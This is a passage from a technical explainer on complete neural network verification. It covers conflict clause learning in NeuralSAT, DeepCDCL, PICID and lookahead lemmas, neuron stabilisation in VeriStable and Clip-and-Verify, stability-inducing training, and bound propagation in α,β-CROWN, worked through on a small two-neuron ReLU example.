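The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show a benefit of learning. A clause of 16 literals excludes one assignment in 65,536, whether the network has 100 neurons or 62,464. A branch-and-bound verifier also excludes one in 65,536 when it closes a case after 16 decisions, and it does so without recording anything. (Most of the excluded assignments are impossible for any input anyway.)

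A learned clause saves work only if it excludes cases that the search would otherwise visit later. A clause that lists the whole path of decisions does not do this within the same run. Suppose the solver closes a case after decisions d1 to d16 and records "not all of d1 to d16". It then reverses one of these decisions to move on. Every later case in that run contains a reversed decision and so already satisfies the clause.

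A learned clause becomes useful if it is shorter than the path. Suppose that, on specification A, the solver decides that x3 is active and then that x4 is inactive, and the theory check reports a conflict. The whole-path clause is "x3 inactive or x4 active". But x4 being inactive rules out a violation on its own, whatever the state of x3, so the solver can learn the shorter clause "x4 active". It then jumps back past both decisions and never tries x4 inactive again. With the whole-path clause, it would have to refute "x4 inactive" a second time if it later tried x3 inactive.

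A learned clause can also help when the search changes its order, because a new path may then lead to an old contradiction through a different sequence of assignments. However, the clause has no effect until all but one of its literals are false. In a clause with 16 literals, 15 must first become false, by decision or by propagation.

### Which clauses NeuralSAT learns

The resolution example started from a clause, c4, that had become false. When the theory check finds the conflict, there is no such clause, so the solver has to construct one. Duong and colleagues don't explain how, but their trace of specification A strongly suggests a method. In iteration 4, they attribute the conflict to the full assignment, x3 active and x4 active, and then drop x3 because it was implied. On a longer path, this procedure would drop every assignment implied by others and keep every decision.

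The published description of NeuralSAT includes no step that looks for a smaller set of decisions. It mentions minimising unsatisfiable cores, which are subsets of constraints that contradict each other, only as future work to help debug networks. *PICID* lists NeuralSAT among verifiers that either learn naive clauses or call a solver again to shorten them, but doesn't specify which NeuralSAT does. The published description fits naive clause learning.

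If that is right, theory conflicts produce no real backjumps. When a learned clause has one literal from every level, its second-highest literal is at the level just below the current one, so the solver returns to the same level as in ordinary backtracking. A single run would then explore the same cases as branch and bound with the same splits. The paper illustrates a run in which clauses prune the tree, but that run relies on a learned clause, "v2 or v3", that omits an earlier decision about v1. The paper doesn't explain where this clause comes from, though it could come from a previous run with a different order.

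### Restarts

A restart discards all decisions and begins again with a different order of splits, but keeps the learned clauses. Keeping them is safe because every learned clause follows from the original problem. Restarting can also make whole-path clauses useful.

Duong and colleagues tested restarts on their 60 hard image-network problems, allowing 1,800 seconds for each. NeuralSAT restarted after 300 branches or 50 seconds, at most three times. It solved 58 problems with restarts and 38 without. The median number of decisions fell by 9% and the median number of iterations by 11%, even though each restart repeats some work. On the ten easiest problems, restarts only added time.

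All 60 specifications are true, so the experiment measures certification. Whether restarts also help NeuralSAT find counterexamples remains untested there.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the clauses. The experiment compared the full algorithm with one that never restarts, but not with restarts without learned clauses or a search without clause learning. Restarting with a new random seed can help a lot when one bad early split makes a run hopeless, which is why SAT solvers adopted restarts. Duong and colleagues argue, however, that restarting without clauses would bring limited benefit because it merely reruns the verifier with another seed.

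A better order of splits in the later runs may account for much of the 53%, since a rough count suggests that the learned clauses exclude only a small share of assignments. The first three runs process at most about 900 branches, so they can record at most about 900 clauses. If each had 16 literals, together they would exclude no more than 1.4% of all assignments. They could save a larger share of the work, since the search concentrates on certain neurons, and 16 is the average from a different network.

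The NeuralSAT project page describes a later version that restarts when it has processed too many cases or has too many left to check. On a set of hard digit-recognition problems with a 900-second limit, this version solved 38 problems with parallel search and an extra step that fixes stable neurons, and 48 when it also used restarts. Restarts slowed it down on the 23 easiest of those 48 and sped it up on the other 25. This comparison also does not include a version that restarts without keeping its clauses. The tool has changed little in competition since 2025, as the 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues lists the same code version as the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues.

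### Keeping clauses for the next question

A solver can reuse learned clauses after a restart on the same problem. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reuses them on other problems about the same network. People often run a verifier on a series of related problems, for example to find the largest safe perturbation of an image, and most verifiers solve each one without using what they learned from the earlier ones.

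A clause remains valid if the new question is stricter, meaning that its input region lies inside the old one and its set of violating outputs lies inside the old set. A combination of cases that was impossible before is then still impossible. The two specifications for the small network show how this works. Specification B looks for x5 > −0.75 and specification A for x5 > 0, in the same box. Every output that violates A also violates B, so the clause "x4 active" from B holds for A as well, and a solver that has finished B can skip the first two iterations of A. The rule does not allow the reverse. (In this case the clause happens to hold for both, but the solver would have to prove that again.)

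The order of the queries therefore affects which learned clauses can be reused. In a search for the largest safe perturbation, clauses learned at size 0.1 remain valid at 0.05, but the reverse may not hold.

Elsaleh and colleagues added the reuse of learned clauses to Marabou. Their clauses are full, unshortened decision paths, so any gain comes from reuse. At each new case, a SAT solver checks the current neuron states against the inherited clauses and may reject the case or fix more neurons. They tested the method on finding the largest safe perturbation, dividing the input region step by step, and finding a minimal set of input features that determines a prediction. The speedups reached 1.9×.

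### DeepCDCL: solving again to find the cause

To learn shorter clauses, a verifier has to determine which decisions are needed for a contradiction. *DeepCDCL* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) does this with elastic filtering, an older linear programming technique that Planet also used. The technique gives each decision a slack variable, which measures how far a solution departs from that decision. A linear program minimises the total slack, then the method enforces the decision with the largest slack and solves again. It repeats this until the program has no solution, and then forms the clause from the enforced decisions.

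In the earlier example on specification A, the path is "x3 active, x4 inactive". With the triangle relaxation, reaching x5 = 0 requires x4 = 1 at the input (1, −1). This departs from "x4 inactive" by 1 and from "x3 active" by 0, because the pre-activation of x3 is 0 there. The method therefore enforces "x4 inactive" first. That alone makes a violation impossible, so the learned clause is "x4 active".

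Each round requires solving another linear program, and Liu and colleagues found that this took a lot of time, so they moved the work to separate threads. A solver thread records the whole path as a clause and continues, while an analysis thread tries to shorten the clause and puts the result in a shared pool. The analysis threads take only the most recent paths so they don't fall behind.

DeepCDCL uses Marabou to check the individual cases, and Liu and colleagues compared it with Marabou alone, using 20 threads for each. On ACAS Xu, DeepCDCL solved 47 more unsatisfiable problems and two more satisfiable ones than Marabou. On digit classifiers, with the problems that a PGD attack could falsify removed, it solved four more unsatisfiable problems and six fewer satisfiable ones, although it solved three satisfiable ones that Marabou did not. In one case study, Marabou explored 179 cases and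 DeepCDCL explored 17.

The learned clauses account for only part of this, because Liu and colleagues also limited how often the tool divides the input region and simplified the data that Marabou keeps for backtracking. They did not measure the effect of each change separately.

### PICID: reading the cause from the proof

PICID, also built on Marabou, avoids the extra linear programs. When a linear program has no solution, some weighted sum of its equations cannot hold within the variables' bounds. The weights are a proof of infeasibility, and the simplex method produces them as it runs. Any decision whose bounds don't appear in the sum was not needed for the proof.

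On the same path, the proof takes a single equation:

x5 + x3 − x4 + 1 = 0

A violation means x5 > 0. ReLU outputs are never negative, so x3 ≥ 0. The decision "x4 inactive" gives x4 ≤ 0. The left side is therefore greater than 1 and can't be 0. This conflict depends only on the decision about x4, so the learned clause is "x4 active".

In a larger network, many bounds come from earlier deductions, such as the solver fixing a neuron two steps before. PICID first removes deductions that the proof doesn't need, using a procedure from *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), which had suggested this use of its analysis. It then traces each remaining deduction back to the decisions behind it and stores the result to avoid repeating the work. The clause may not be the shortest possible, because another proof of the same conflict might use fewer decisions.

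The same analysis supplies the reasons for neurons that the theory solver fixes. If the recorded reason for a fixed neuron is every decision made so far, resolution brings all those decisions back into the clause. A precise reason brings back only the decisions that contributed to fixing the neuron, so the solver can skip levels when it backjumps.

PICID's developers compared it with a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format. On unsatisfiable queries that all the compared configurations solved, PICID was 2.3 to 5 times faster on average, depending on the benchmark. On satisfiable ones, it ranged from 2.9 times faster to about 1.5 times slower. The gain includes the effect of a change in how PICID chooses neurons, which now combines Marabou's rule with one from SAT solvers.

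Good clauses don't make up for weak bounds. In the same tests on ACAS Xu, NeuralSAT proved 135 queries and single-threaded PICID proved 95, even though NeuralSAT's clauses are probably longer. PICID's bounds are weaker because it leaves out the bounding methods that are hard to turn into proofs. NeuralSAT also splits the input box on networks this small.

### Learning clauses before any conflict

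All these methods learn constraints only after the search fails. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, also look for constraints before the search starts. For each unstable neuron, their method assumes first that it is active, then that it is inactive, and tightens the bounds in one quick pass each time. If an assumption leads to a contradiction, the opposite must hold. If an assumption forces another neuron into one state, the method records an implication.

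On specification A, this gives almost everything the four iterations found. Assuming x4 is inactive leads to a contradiction, so x4 must be active, which forces x3 to be active too. The remaining linear program then proves the specification without any decisions.

The two assumptions about a neuron also yield better bounds for the rest of the network. Without the specification, x5 is at most −1 if x4 is inactive and at most 0.5 if x4 is active. One of these cases must hold, so x5 is at most 0.5, which improves on the original bound of 1.

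Davis and Wu also use the implications to shorten clauses. Suppose the search has ruled out the combination "x4 active, x3 active, x9 inactive". Since x4 active implies x3 active, the condition on x3 is redundant and "x4 active, x9 inactive" is already impossible. If the implications alone don't shorten a combination, the method rebuilds it one neuron at a time, starting with those that tightened the bounds most, and recomputes the bounds after each addition. Once the bounds contradict each other, it can leave out the remaining neurons.

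Compared with a baseline of PICID's clauses in Marabou, the method raised the number of proofs from 99 to 124 on ACAS Xu and from 102 to 137 on digit classifiers, a 34% gain. In α,β-CROWN, whose branch-and-bound search records impossible combinations as linear cuts, it added only one to four proofs on each of four benchmarks. Its main effect there was to make the search smaller, and on one set of image networks the average number of cases fell from 9,096 to 2,652.

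Shorter clauses explain only part of this. On the digit classifiers, the shortening step seems to have been active on 16 problems, fewer than the 35 additional proofs. Bound improvements were far more common, at about 1,000 per problem. Davis and Wu did not switch the parts off one at a time, so how much each part contributed is unknown.

### Learned clauses and counterexamples

The table gives the change in the number of problems solved within the time limit when each method is added to its baseline. The PICID results are for the single-threaded version.

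| Method and baseline | Benchmark | Unsat | Sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCDCL, compared with Marabou | ACAS Xu | +47 | +2 |
| | Digit classifiers | +4 | −6 |
| PICID, compared with Marabou | ACAS Xu | +13 | +2 |
| | Controllers (CERSYVE) | +1 | 0 |
| | Text classifiers (SafeNLP) | +44 | +42 |
| | Digit classifiers | +44 | −11 |
| Lookahead, compared with PICID | ACAS Xu | +25 | 0 |
| | Digit classifiers | +35 | +2 |
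| | Text classifiers (SafeNLP) | +24 | −21 |

Every entry for unsatisfiable problems is positive, while the satisfiable ones go both ways. (PICID's digit results count queries about one wrong label at a time, nine for each specification, so 11 fewer satisfiable queries need not mean 11 fewer violated specifications.)

The difference makes sense because a proof has to close every case, while a counterexample search needs only one case that contains a counterexample and may reach it early or late. Each case that a clause removes therefore saves work in a proof. In a counterexample search, clauses remove cases that contain no counterexample, but they don't show which of the remaining cases does contain one. Davis and Wu attribute their loss on the text classifiers to chance, because the added reasoning changes the order in which Marabou visits the cases. Liu and colleagues give a more specific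 reason for DeepCDCL. Once it enters a part of the tree without counterexamples, it stays there until it has proved that there are none, while Marabou's threads spread out over more of the tree.

PICID's 42 additional counterexamples on the text classifiers show that learned clauses can help when the search faces large regions that contain no counterexamples. Where attacks work well, they may find a counterexample before the search begins, as PGD did in all 307 satisfiable problems in Davis and Wu's tests with α,β-CROWN.

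## Neuron stability: removing case splits

A learned clause stops the solver from repeating a combination of cases that has already failed. A stable neuron can only be in one state, so the solver has no cases to choose between for that neuron. Each time a verifier proves an undecided neuron stable, it halves the number of activation patterns left, so ten such proofs leave about a thousandth of them. Whether a neuron is stable depends on which inputs one considers, and there are three useful choices.

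### Stable for which inputs?

The usual definition of stability covers every input in the region. In the small network, z3 = −0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1 ranges from −0.5 to 2.5, and z4 = x1 + x2 − 1 ranges from −4 to 2. Both ranges include zero, so neither neuron is stable over the region.

Partway through a search, only the inputs that fit the decisions made so far matter. Suppose the solver has decided that x4 is active, so x2 ≥ 1 − x1. Substituting this into z3 gives

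z3 ≥ −0.5x1 + 0.5(1 − x1) + 1 = 1.5 − x1.

Since x1 is at most 1, z3 is at least 0.5, which it reaches at (1, 0). So x3 is stable within this case, although it is not stable over the whole region.

One can also consider only the inputs that violate the specification, which for specification B fill a triangle with corners at (1, 2), (5/6, 2) and (1, 1.5). A linear function on a triangle takes its smallest value at a corner. At the corners, z3 is 1.5, 1.58 and 1.25, and z4 is 2, 1.83 and 1.5. These values are all positive, so both neurons are active at every counterexample. A solver given this fact could find a counterexample with a single linear program and no decisions.

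| Inputs considered | Range of z3 | Range of z4 | Stable neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole box | −0.5 to 2.5 | −4 to 2 | none |
| Those with x4 active | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0 to 2 | x3 |
| Those that violate B | 1.25 to 1.58 | 1.5 to 2 | x3 and x4 |

If a neuron is stable over the region or within a case, the state that the solver discards contains no inputs. If it is stable only among violations, the discarded state contains no counterexamples but may contain many other inputs. For example, the solver can discard the inactive state of x4, even though x4 is inactive on three quarters of the box. Stability among violations also depends on the output condition. If the specification required x5 ≤ −1.2 instead, (1, −2) would be a counterexample with both neurons inactive, so the solver could no longer discard their inactive states.

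### What precision costs

The bound of 1.5 came from the triangle of counterexamples, but a solver doesn't know where the counterexamples are. It can use a relaxation instead. A violation of specification B requires x4 to be at least x3 + 0.25 (counting the boundary as a violation, as linear programs do). The upper edge of x4's triangle relaxation is x4 ≤ (z4 + 4)/3, so

z4 ≥ 3x3 − 3.25.

The lowest z4 occurs at the bottom of the box, where x2 = −2. There z4 = x1 − 3, and x3 is at least z3 = −0.5x1. The inequality becomes x1 − 3 ≥ −1.5x1 − 3.25, so x1 ≥ −0.1 and z4 ≥ −3.1.

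The relaxation raises the lower bound only from −4 to −3.1, and x4 remains unstable. At the minimum, the relaxation sets x4 to 0.3, while the real neuron outputs 0. Planet needs several rounds of tightening to push the bound above zero.

Calculating a neuron's exact minimum gives 1.5 at once, but doing this for even one neuron is as hard as checking the specification. The solver must determine whether any input satisfies the exact constraints. Any such input is a counterexample, and if there are none, the specification holds.

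A compromise is to treat only some neurons exactly. Suppose the solver keeps the triangle for x3 but splits x4 into its two cases. If x4 is inactive, x5 is at most −1 and no violation is possible. If x4 is active, the lowest possible value of z4 is again 1.5. This is still a case split, but it happens inside a small side calculation whose result the rest of the search can use.

### VeriStable

VeriStable extends NeuralSAT by looking for neurons that are stable within the current case. Duong and colleagues call this "state-sensitive" because the result depends on the decisions made so far. The step, called stabilisation, runs between unit propagation and the theory check, but not every time.

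Stabilisation uses a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each undecided neuron with pre-activation z between l and u and output x, the program adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, along with these constraints:

- x ≥ z and x ≥ 0
- x ≤ u·a
- x ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a is 1, the last constraint becomes x ≤ z, so x must equal z. If a is 0, the second constraint forces x to be 0. The solver has already fixed a for the neurons it has decided, so this program is easier to solve than one for the whole verification problem.

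Letting a take any value between 0 and 1 gives the triangle relaxation again. For x4, the constraints are x4 ≤ 2a and x4 ≤ z4 + 4(1 − a). x4 can be largest when the two right-hand sides are equal, at a = (z4 + 4)/6, which gives x4 ≤ (z4 + 4)/3. A MILP solver usually starts from this relaxation and improves the bound by forcing the a's to 0 or 1. If it runs out of time, the bound proved so far is looser but still valid, and VeriStable can continue its search.

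The paper's worked example uses a network with inputs x0 and x1, four hidden neurons in two layers, and outputs y0 and y1. One neuron in the second layer starts with a pre-activation range of −0.16 to 0.9. With the whole-number variables, stabilisation raises the lower end to exactly 0, which makes the neuron stable and leaves three to decide. The triangle relaxation alone would have raised it only to about −0.04, so the neuron would have stayed unstable.

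A large network has too many undecided neurons to treat them all this way, so VeriStable selects some:

1. Rank the undecided neurons by how close either of their bounds is to zero, and take the first k. Duong and colleagues used k = 64 in their comparison with other verifiers.
2. For each of these neurons, tighten the bound closer to zero.
3. If the neuron is still unstable, tighten its other bound too.

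A bound near zero needs only a small improvement to cross it, so the neuron with the bound closest to zero ranks first. In the small network this is x3, because its lower bound is −0.5, while x4's nearest bound is 2. At the start of the search, tightening x3 achieves nothing because −0.5 is already exact. Once x4 is active, the first calculation raises x3's lower bound to 0.5, which fixes x3 as active.

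This rule finds neurons that are easy to stabilise, which may not be the ones that matter most for the output. Whether specification B can be violated depends mainly on x4, but x4 ranks second. VeriStable would also begin with x4's upper bound, which can't be improved, rather than the lower bound that keeps it unstable.

### Does VeriStable use the output condition?

If the MILP also required a violation, VeriStable could find neurons that are stable among violations. The paper is unclear about whether the MILP requires one. Duong and colleagues write that they build it from the specification, the network and the current decisions, and their pseudocode passes the output condition to that step, but none of the constraints they list involves the output condition.

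The worked example suggests that VeriStable does not restrict the program to violations. The specification there is y0 > y1, and the bound of exactly 0 comes from the input (2, −1). The network's outputs at that input are about 0.03 and −0.72, which satisfy the specification, so a program restricted to violations would have excluded the input. Because the specification holds, an exact program with that restriction would have had no solution, and the proof would have been complete before the first decision.

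### Parallel search and the ablation

VeriStable also searches many cases in parallel. When it splits on a neuron, it adds both cases to a list instead of guessing one and backtracking if the guess fails. In each round, it takes up to n cases from the list, processes them together, and pools the clauses learned from those that fail. Duong and colleagues used n = 4,000, enough to cover every combination of states for 11 neurons in one round.

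To measure the effect of each change, they ran VeriStable on 51 hard digit-classification problems with a 900-second limit per problem. The average times below count each timeout as 900 seconds.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT baseline | 4 | 867 |
| Stabilisation | 6 | 833 |
| Parallel search | 14 | 713 |
| Parallel search and restarts | 17 | 741 |
| Parallel search and stabilisation | 38 | 431 |
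| All three | 48 | 330 |

Stabilisation adds only two solved problems to the baseline, but 24 to parallel search and 31 to parallel search with restarts. Duong and colleagues explain that stable neurons narrow the search tree, so a parallel search that handles a fixed number of cases per round covers a larger share of it. Stabilisation, parallel search and restarts together produce the twelvefold improvement they report, from 4 solved problems to 48.

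Stabilisation takes a noticeable share of the running time. The proportion of neurons it fixes is low on average but varies widely, and it fixes more neurons early in the search than later. Fixing a neuron early also saves more work, since fixing one at the start halves the whole search, while fixing one after ten decisions affects only one branch in about a thousand.

All 51 specifications are true, so the table shows that stabilisation helps with certification. It doesn't show whether stabilisation helps find counterexamples.

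### Cheaper bounds from the output condition

Other work does restrict the bounds to violating inputs. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023) describes a method for enclosing the set of inputs that lead to given outputs. If the given outputs are the violating ones, these inputs are the counterexamples. The method includes the output condition when it computes bounds on hidden neurons, and repeated tightening improved those bounds by two orders of magnitude.

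Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, present a faster approach that is now part of α,β-CROWN. It reuses linear bounds that the verifier has already computed. In the small network, replacing x3 by its lower bound z3 and x4 by its upper bound (z4 + 4)/3 gives

x5 ≤ (5/6)x1 − (1/6)x2 − 1.

A violation of specification B therefore requires 5x1 − x2 > 1.5. Since x2 is at least −2, x1 must be greater than −0.1. The verifier can discard the part of the box where x1 ≤ −0.1 and recompute the lower bound of z4 as −0.1 − 2 − 1 = −3.1. The linear program gave the same bound, but this calculation needs only a few arithmetic operations.

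Cutting is more effective after a split. Suppose the verifier divides the box at x2 = 0. In the lower half, z4 can't exceed 0, so x4 is inactive and no violation is possible. In the upper half, z3 is at least 0.5, so x3 is active. The inequality now requires x1 > 0.3, which raises the lower bound of z4 to −0.7 and narrows its triangle. A second cut with the narrower triangle leaves only inputs with x1 above 0.79 and x2 above 0.96, so z4 is above 0.75 and x4 is active too. One linear program then returns (1, 2).

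The same method works for decisions about neurons. If x4 is active, then x1 + x2 > 1, so x2 must be positive, and the lower bound of z3 over the smaller box is 0.5. In deeper layers, the pre-activation is not a linear function of the inputs, so the verifier has only a linear bound on it and cuts off less of the box.

Cutting the box, which Zhou and colleagues call relaxed clipping, discards some information because the result has to be a box again. Complete clipping instead computes the bound of a selected neuron directly from the inequality. For every violating input, 1.5 − 5x1 + x2 is at most zero, so adding any non-negative multiple β of it to z4 can only lower the result. The minimum of the sum over the box is therefore a valid lower bound on z4 among violations:

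1.5β − 1 − |1 − 5β| − 2|1 + β|

At β = 0 this equals −4, the original bound, and it reaches its maximum of −3.1 at β = 0.2. The function is piecewise linear, so the verifier can find the best β by checking the points where the pieces meet, however many inputs the network has. When there are several inequalities, the verifier adjusts one multiplier at a time.

This method suits graphics processors. In one test, a round of complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds, compared with 2.47 seconds for Gurobi, even though Gurobi was stopped after ten iterations. The two gave similarly accurate bounds. When there are too many unstable neurons to treat, Clip-and-Verify selects those whose relaxation is likely to loosen the output bound most. In the small network, it would select x4, which VeriStable's rule ranks second.

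The table compares total subproblems and total time on three competition benchmarks. The version with relaxed clipping also cuts each half separately after a split.

| Benchmark | Method | Subproblems (millions) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | No clipping | 7.2 | 281 |
| | Relaxed | 2.6 | 150 |
| | Complete | 1.5 | 169 |
| Controllers (LSNC) | No clipping | 142.3 | 115 |
| | Relaxed | 66.4 | 98 |
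| | Complete | 5.3 | 84 |
| Computer systems (NN4Sys) | No clipping | 4.4 | 1,581 |
| | Relaxed | 2.3 | 1,166 |
| | Complete | 2.1 | 2,846 |

Complete clipping always leaves the fewest subproblems, but it is fastest only on the controllers. On NN4Sys, it removes few more subproblems than relaxed clipping does, and the total time more than doubles. More precise bounds are therefore worth computing only if they save enough later work. The times cover only specifications that the tools proved, so this too is evidence about certification.

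### Could stability help find counterexamples?

In principle, neuron stability should help NeuralSAT find violations. Its search returns sat only once every neuron has a value and a single linear program can supply the input, and it doesn't have to decide stable neurons. On specification B, stability within a case reduces the number of decisions to one, and stability among violations reduces it to zero.

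Fewer decisions also mean fewer chances to guess wrong. Suppose 20 neurons are undecided and only one combination of their states contains a counterexample. Random guessing picks that combination about once in a million attempts. If deciding ten of the neurons makes the other ten stable, the chance rises to about one in a thousand. A real search does better because its bounds rule out many wrong guesses early, but refuting them still takes time.

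The benefit could be small in practice, because attacks, or checks on candidate inputs during the search, may find a counterexample long before every neuron is fixed. Stability could help mainly with violations that the attacks miss.

There is little evidence on whether stabilisation helps find counterexamples. In a wider test by Duong and colleagues, VeriStable found counterexamples for all 136 specifications known to be violated. The baseline, NeuralSAT, found them for 135, which left almost no room for improvement. VeriStable also used parallel search and restarts, so the extra counterexample can't be credited to stabilisation.

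Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *NeuralSAT*, describe a newer version of the tool that also tries to solve the complete verification problem with the same MILP encoding when the network is small. On a set of text classifiers, violations found rose from 640 to 648 and proofs from 378 to 411. The three researchers attribute the improvement to the MILP step. An exact encoding can therefore find violations that the tool's attacks and search missed. Both versions use stabilisation, so this comparison doesn't measure its effect.

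A better test would run the same verifier with and without stabilisation on violated specifications where attacks fail, such as those in SoundnessBench.

### Training a network to be stable

Another approach is to train the network so that more of its neurons are stable from the start. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, add a penalty called RS loss to the training objective. For a neuron with bounds l and u around a training input, the penalty is

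−tanh(1 + l·u).

If both bounds have the same sign, l·u is positive and the penalty is low. For instance, bounds of 0.5 and 2 give −0.96. The penalty is higher if the bounds lie on either side of zero. With the bounds from the small network, it would be 0.24 for x3 and almost exactly 1 for x4. The tanh function is nearly flat at x4's value, so the penalty would hardly change x4's weights. The penalty mainly affects neurons that are already close to stable.

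*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) proposes penalising a neuron's distance from stability instead. Moving one of the neuron's bounds towards zero can shrink its triangle and make the relaxation more precise, even if the neuron remains unstable.

Xiao and colleagues found that RS loss made verification 4 to 13 times faster, but an earlier step in their method had a larger effect. In that step, they trained the network to use fewer and smaller weights and then removed the smallest ones, which simplified the verifier's equations. On a digit classifier trained to resist attacks, the verifier could prove robustness for only 19% of the images tried without this step, with an hour for each. With it, the verifier proved robustness for 89%, with two minutes for each. Much of the overall gain therefore had little to do with stability.

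RS loss needs bounds for every neuron during training, and those bounds depend on the chosen perturbation size. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) avoids computing them. For each training input, its method searches for a nearby input that changes the hidden neurons' pre-activations as much as possible, much as PGD searches for a misclassification. It then trains the network to make the two sets of pre-activations more similar.

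On the largest digit classifier tested, with a perturbation size of 0.2, the method made 69% of the neurons stable, compared with 4% for RS loss. α,β-CROWN proved 46% of the robustness specifications for the network produced by the method and 1.5% for the one trained with RS loss. Accuracy on unperturbed images was slightly lower with the method, at 99.0% compared with 99.3%.

At a perturbation size of 0.3, over half of the neurons were stable, but the verifier could not prove any specification within two minutes. Nearly half the neurons were unstable, which left an enormous number of possible activation patterns. Liu and colleagues also report an average time that excludes violated specifications, because an attack can settle those quickly. Like the other researchers working on stability, they are mainly interested in proofs.

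### A different network to verify

Training changes the network, so a result for the new network may not hold for the old one. In the example, raising the bias of x3 from 1 to 1.5 makes z3 range from 0 to 3, so x3 is stable over the whole box and no longer needs a case split. But x3 is now 2 at the input (1, 2), which lowers x5 there from −0.5 to −1. The largest x5 anywhere in the box is also −1, so specification B, which had counterexamples before the change, is now true.

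This helps someone who can deploy the edited network, but not someone who has to check a network already in use or wants to know what is wrong with it. VeriStable and Clip-and-Verify leave the network unchanged, so any counterexample they find applies to the original.

Linearity grafting changes the network more directly by replacing selected ReLUs with linear functions, which need no case split. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) adds a training penalty for the remaining unstable neurons, based on the slope of the upper edge of their triangles. In the small network, this slope is 5/6 for x3 and 1/3 for x4. A stable neuron has a slope of 1 if active and 0 if inactive.

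*An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes that a MILP needs no on/off variable for a stable neuron, and that Serra and colleagues used stable neurons to compress networks in 2020. If a neuron is inactive throughout the input region, one can delete it. If it is always active there, one can replace it with its weighted sum and merge that into the next layer. The smaller network gives the same output as the original for every input in the region, so a proof or counterexample for one also holds for the other, though the two may differ outside the region.

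## How branch-and-bound verifiers find counterexamples

Removing stable neurons shrinks the search, but the unstable ones still need case splits. Many current verifiers, α,β-CROWN among them, organise these splits by branch and bound, a method from integer programming. The verifier keeps a list of the parts of the problem that it has not yet settled. At first the list holds one part, the whole input region. The verifier then repeats three steps:

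1. Take a part from the list and compute an upper bound on the margin there. If the bound is zero or less, the part contains no violation, so discard it.
2. Otherwise, take the input at which the relaxation reaches its bound and run the network on it. If the real margin is positive, return sat.
3. If it is not, split the part in two, on a neuron or on an input, and add both halves to the list.

If the list runs out, the verifier returns unsat. Specification B needs only one split, on x4, as shown earlier. On a large network, the loop's speed depends on how quickly the verifier computes bounds, and the time to find a counterexample also depends on which part it examines next.

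### Bounding thousands of parts at once

Solving a linear program gives a good bound but can be very slow. In *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) found that a commercial solver could not finish even the first linear program in 200 seconds on image networks with roughly 5 to 30 million parameters.

α,β-CROWN uses linear bound propagation instead. It replaces each unstable ReLU with one straight line above its graph and one below, then substitutes these lines backwards from the output until only the inputs remain. The upper line is the sloping edge of the triangle relaxation. The lower line can be any y = αz with α between 0 and 1, because none of these lines ever rises above the graph. The α in the tool's name stands for these slopes.

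In the small network, x5 = −x3 + x4 − 1, so an upper bound on x5 needs the lower line for x3 and the upper line for x4. Substituting them gives

x5 ≤ (1/3 + α/2)x1 + (1/3 − α/2)x2 − α.

A linear function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner, and the signs of the coefficients show which one.

| α | Bound on x5 | Where the function reaches it | Real x5 there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (1, 2) | −0.5 |
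| 2/3 | 0 | x1 = 1 with any x2 | −1.5 to −0.5 |
| 1 | 1/6 | (1, −2) | −1 |

The best slope, 2/3, gives the same bound of 0 as the linear program. A large network has thousands of slopes, and the verifier improves them together in steps that follow the derivative of the bound. Zhou, Brix and colleagues used 20 steps in one set of experiments.

The β parameters account for case splits. Suppose the verifier splits on x3 and considers the inactive half, where x3 = 0 and z3 ≤ 0. With the upper line for x4, x5 is at most (x1 + x2)/3. This expression reaches 1 at (1, 2), but that input is outside the inactive half because x3 is active there. The verifier therefore subtracts β·z3 from the expression, with β ≥ 0. This never lowers the value for inputs in the inactive half, so the maximum over the box is still a valid upper bound. A positive β does lower the value where z3 is positive, as at (1, 2).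 With β = 2/3, the bound falls from 1 to 0.

Any α between 0 and 1 and any β ≥ 0 give a valid bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting them at any time without becoming unsound.

The calculation consists mostly of multiplying by the network's weights, which are the same for every part. Only the states of the split neurons and the values of α and β differ, so a graphics processor can handle thousands of parts in one batch. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) states that a search can visit several orders of magnitude more parts this way than a general integer programming solver can on ordinary processors.

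To reach this speed, existing implementations usually compute the range of each neuron's pre-activation once, at the start, and keep it. The two lines for a neuron depend on this range, and a split elsewhere can narrow it. However, Zhou and colleagues report in the Clip-and-Verify paper that recomputing all the ranges can take 10 seconds per part on a network with three hidden layers. In the half where x3 is inactive, z4 never exceeds −1, so x4 is inactive too and x5 is exactly −1. With the old range for z4, however, the bound stays at 0 and the verifier has to keep splitting.

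### From a bound to a candidate input

Computing a bound also gives an input at which the bounding function reaches that bound. Running the network on this input takes almost no time and shows whether it is a counterexample. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) describes a verifier that looks for counterexamples this way. The verifier in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) instead repeatedly runs a gradient-based attack with different settings.

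A candidate is spurious if the real network satisfies the specification at that input. Spurious candidates occur because the lines allow neuron outputs that the real network can't produce. With α = 1, the candidate for the small network is (1, −2). The bound of 1/6 comes from using x3 = −0.5 and x4 = 2/3 at this input, but both are 0 in the real network, so x5 is −1 and the input satisfies specification B.

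A better bound does not always come with a better candidate. The slope α = 0 gives the worst bound in the table, yet its candidate, (1, 2), is a real counterexample. The verifier tunes the slopes to discard parts, so the final candidate may be less useful than one from an earlier tuning step. Testing the candidates from several steps would add little work.

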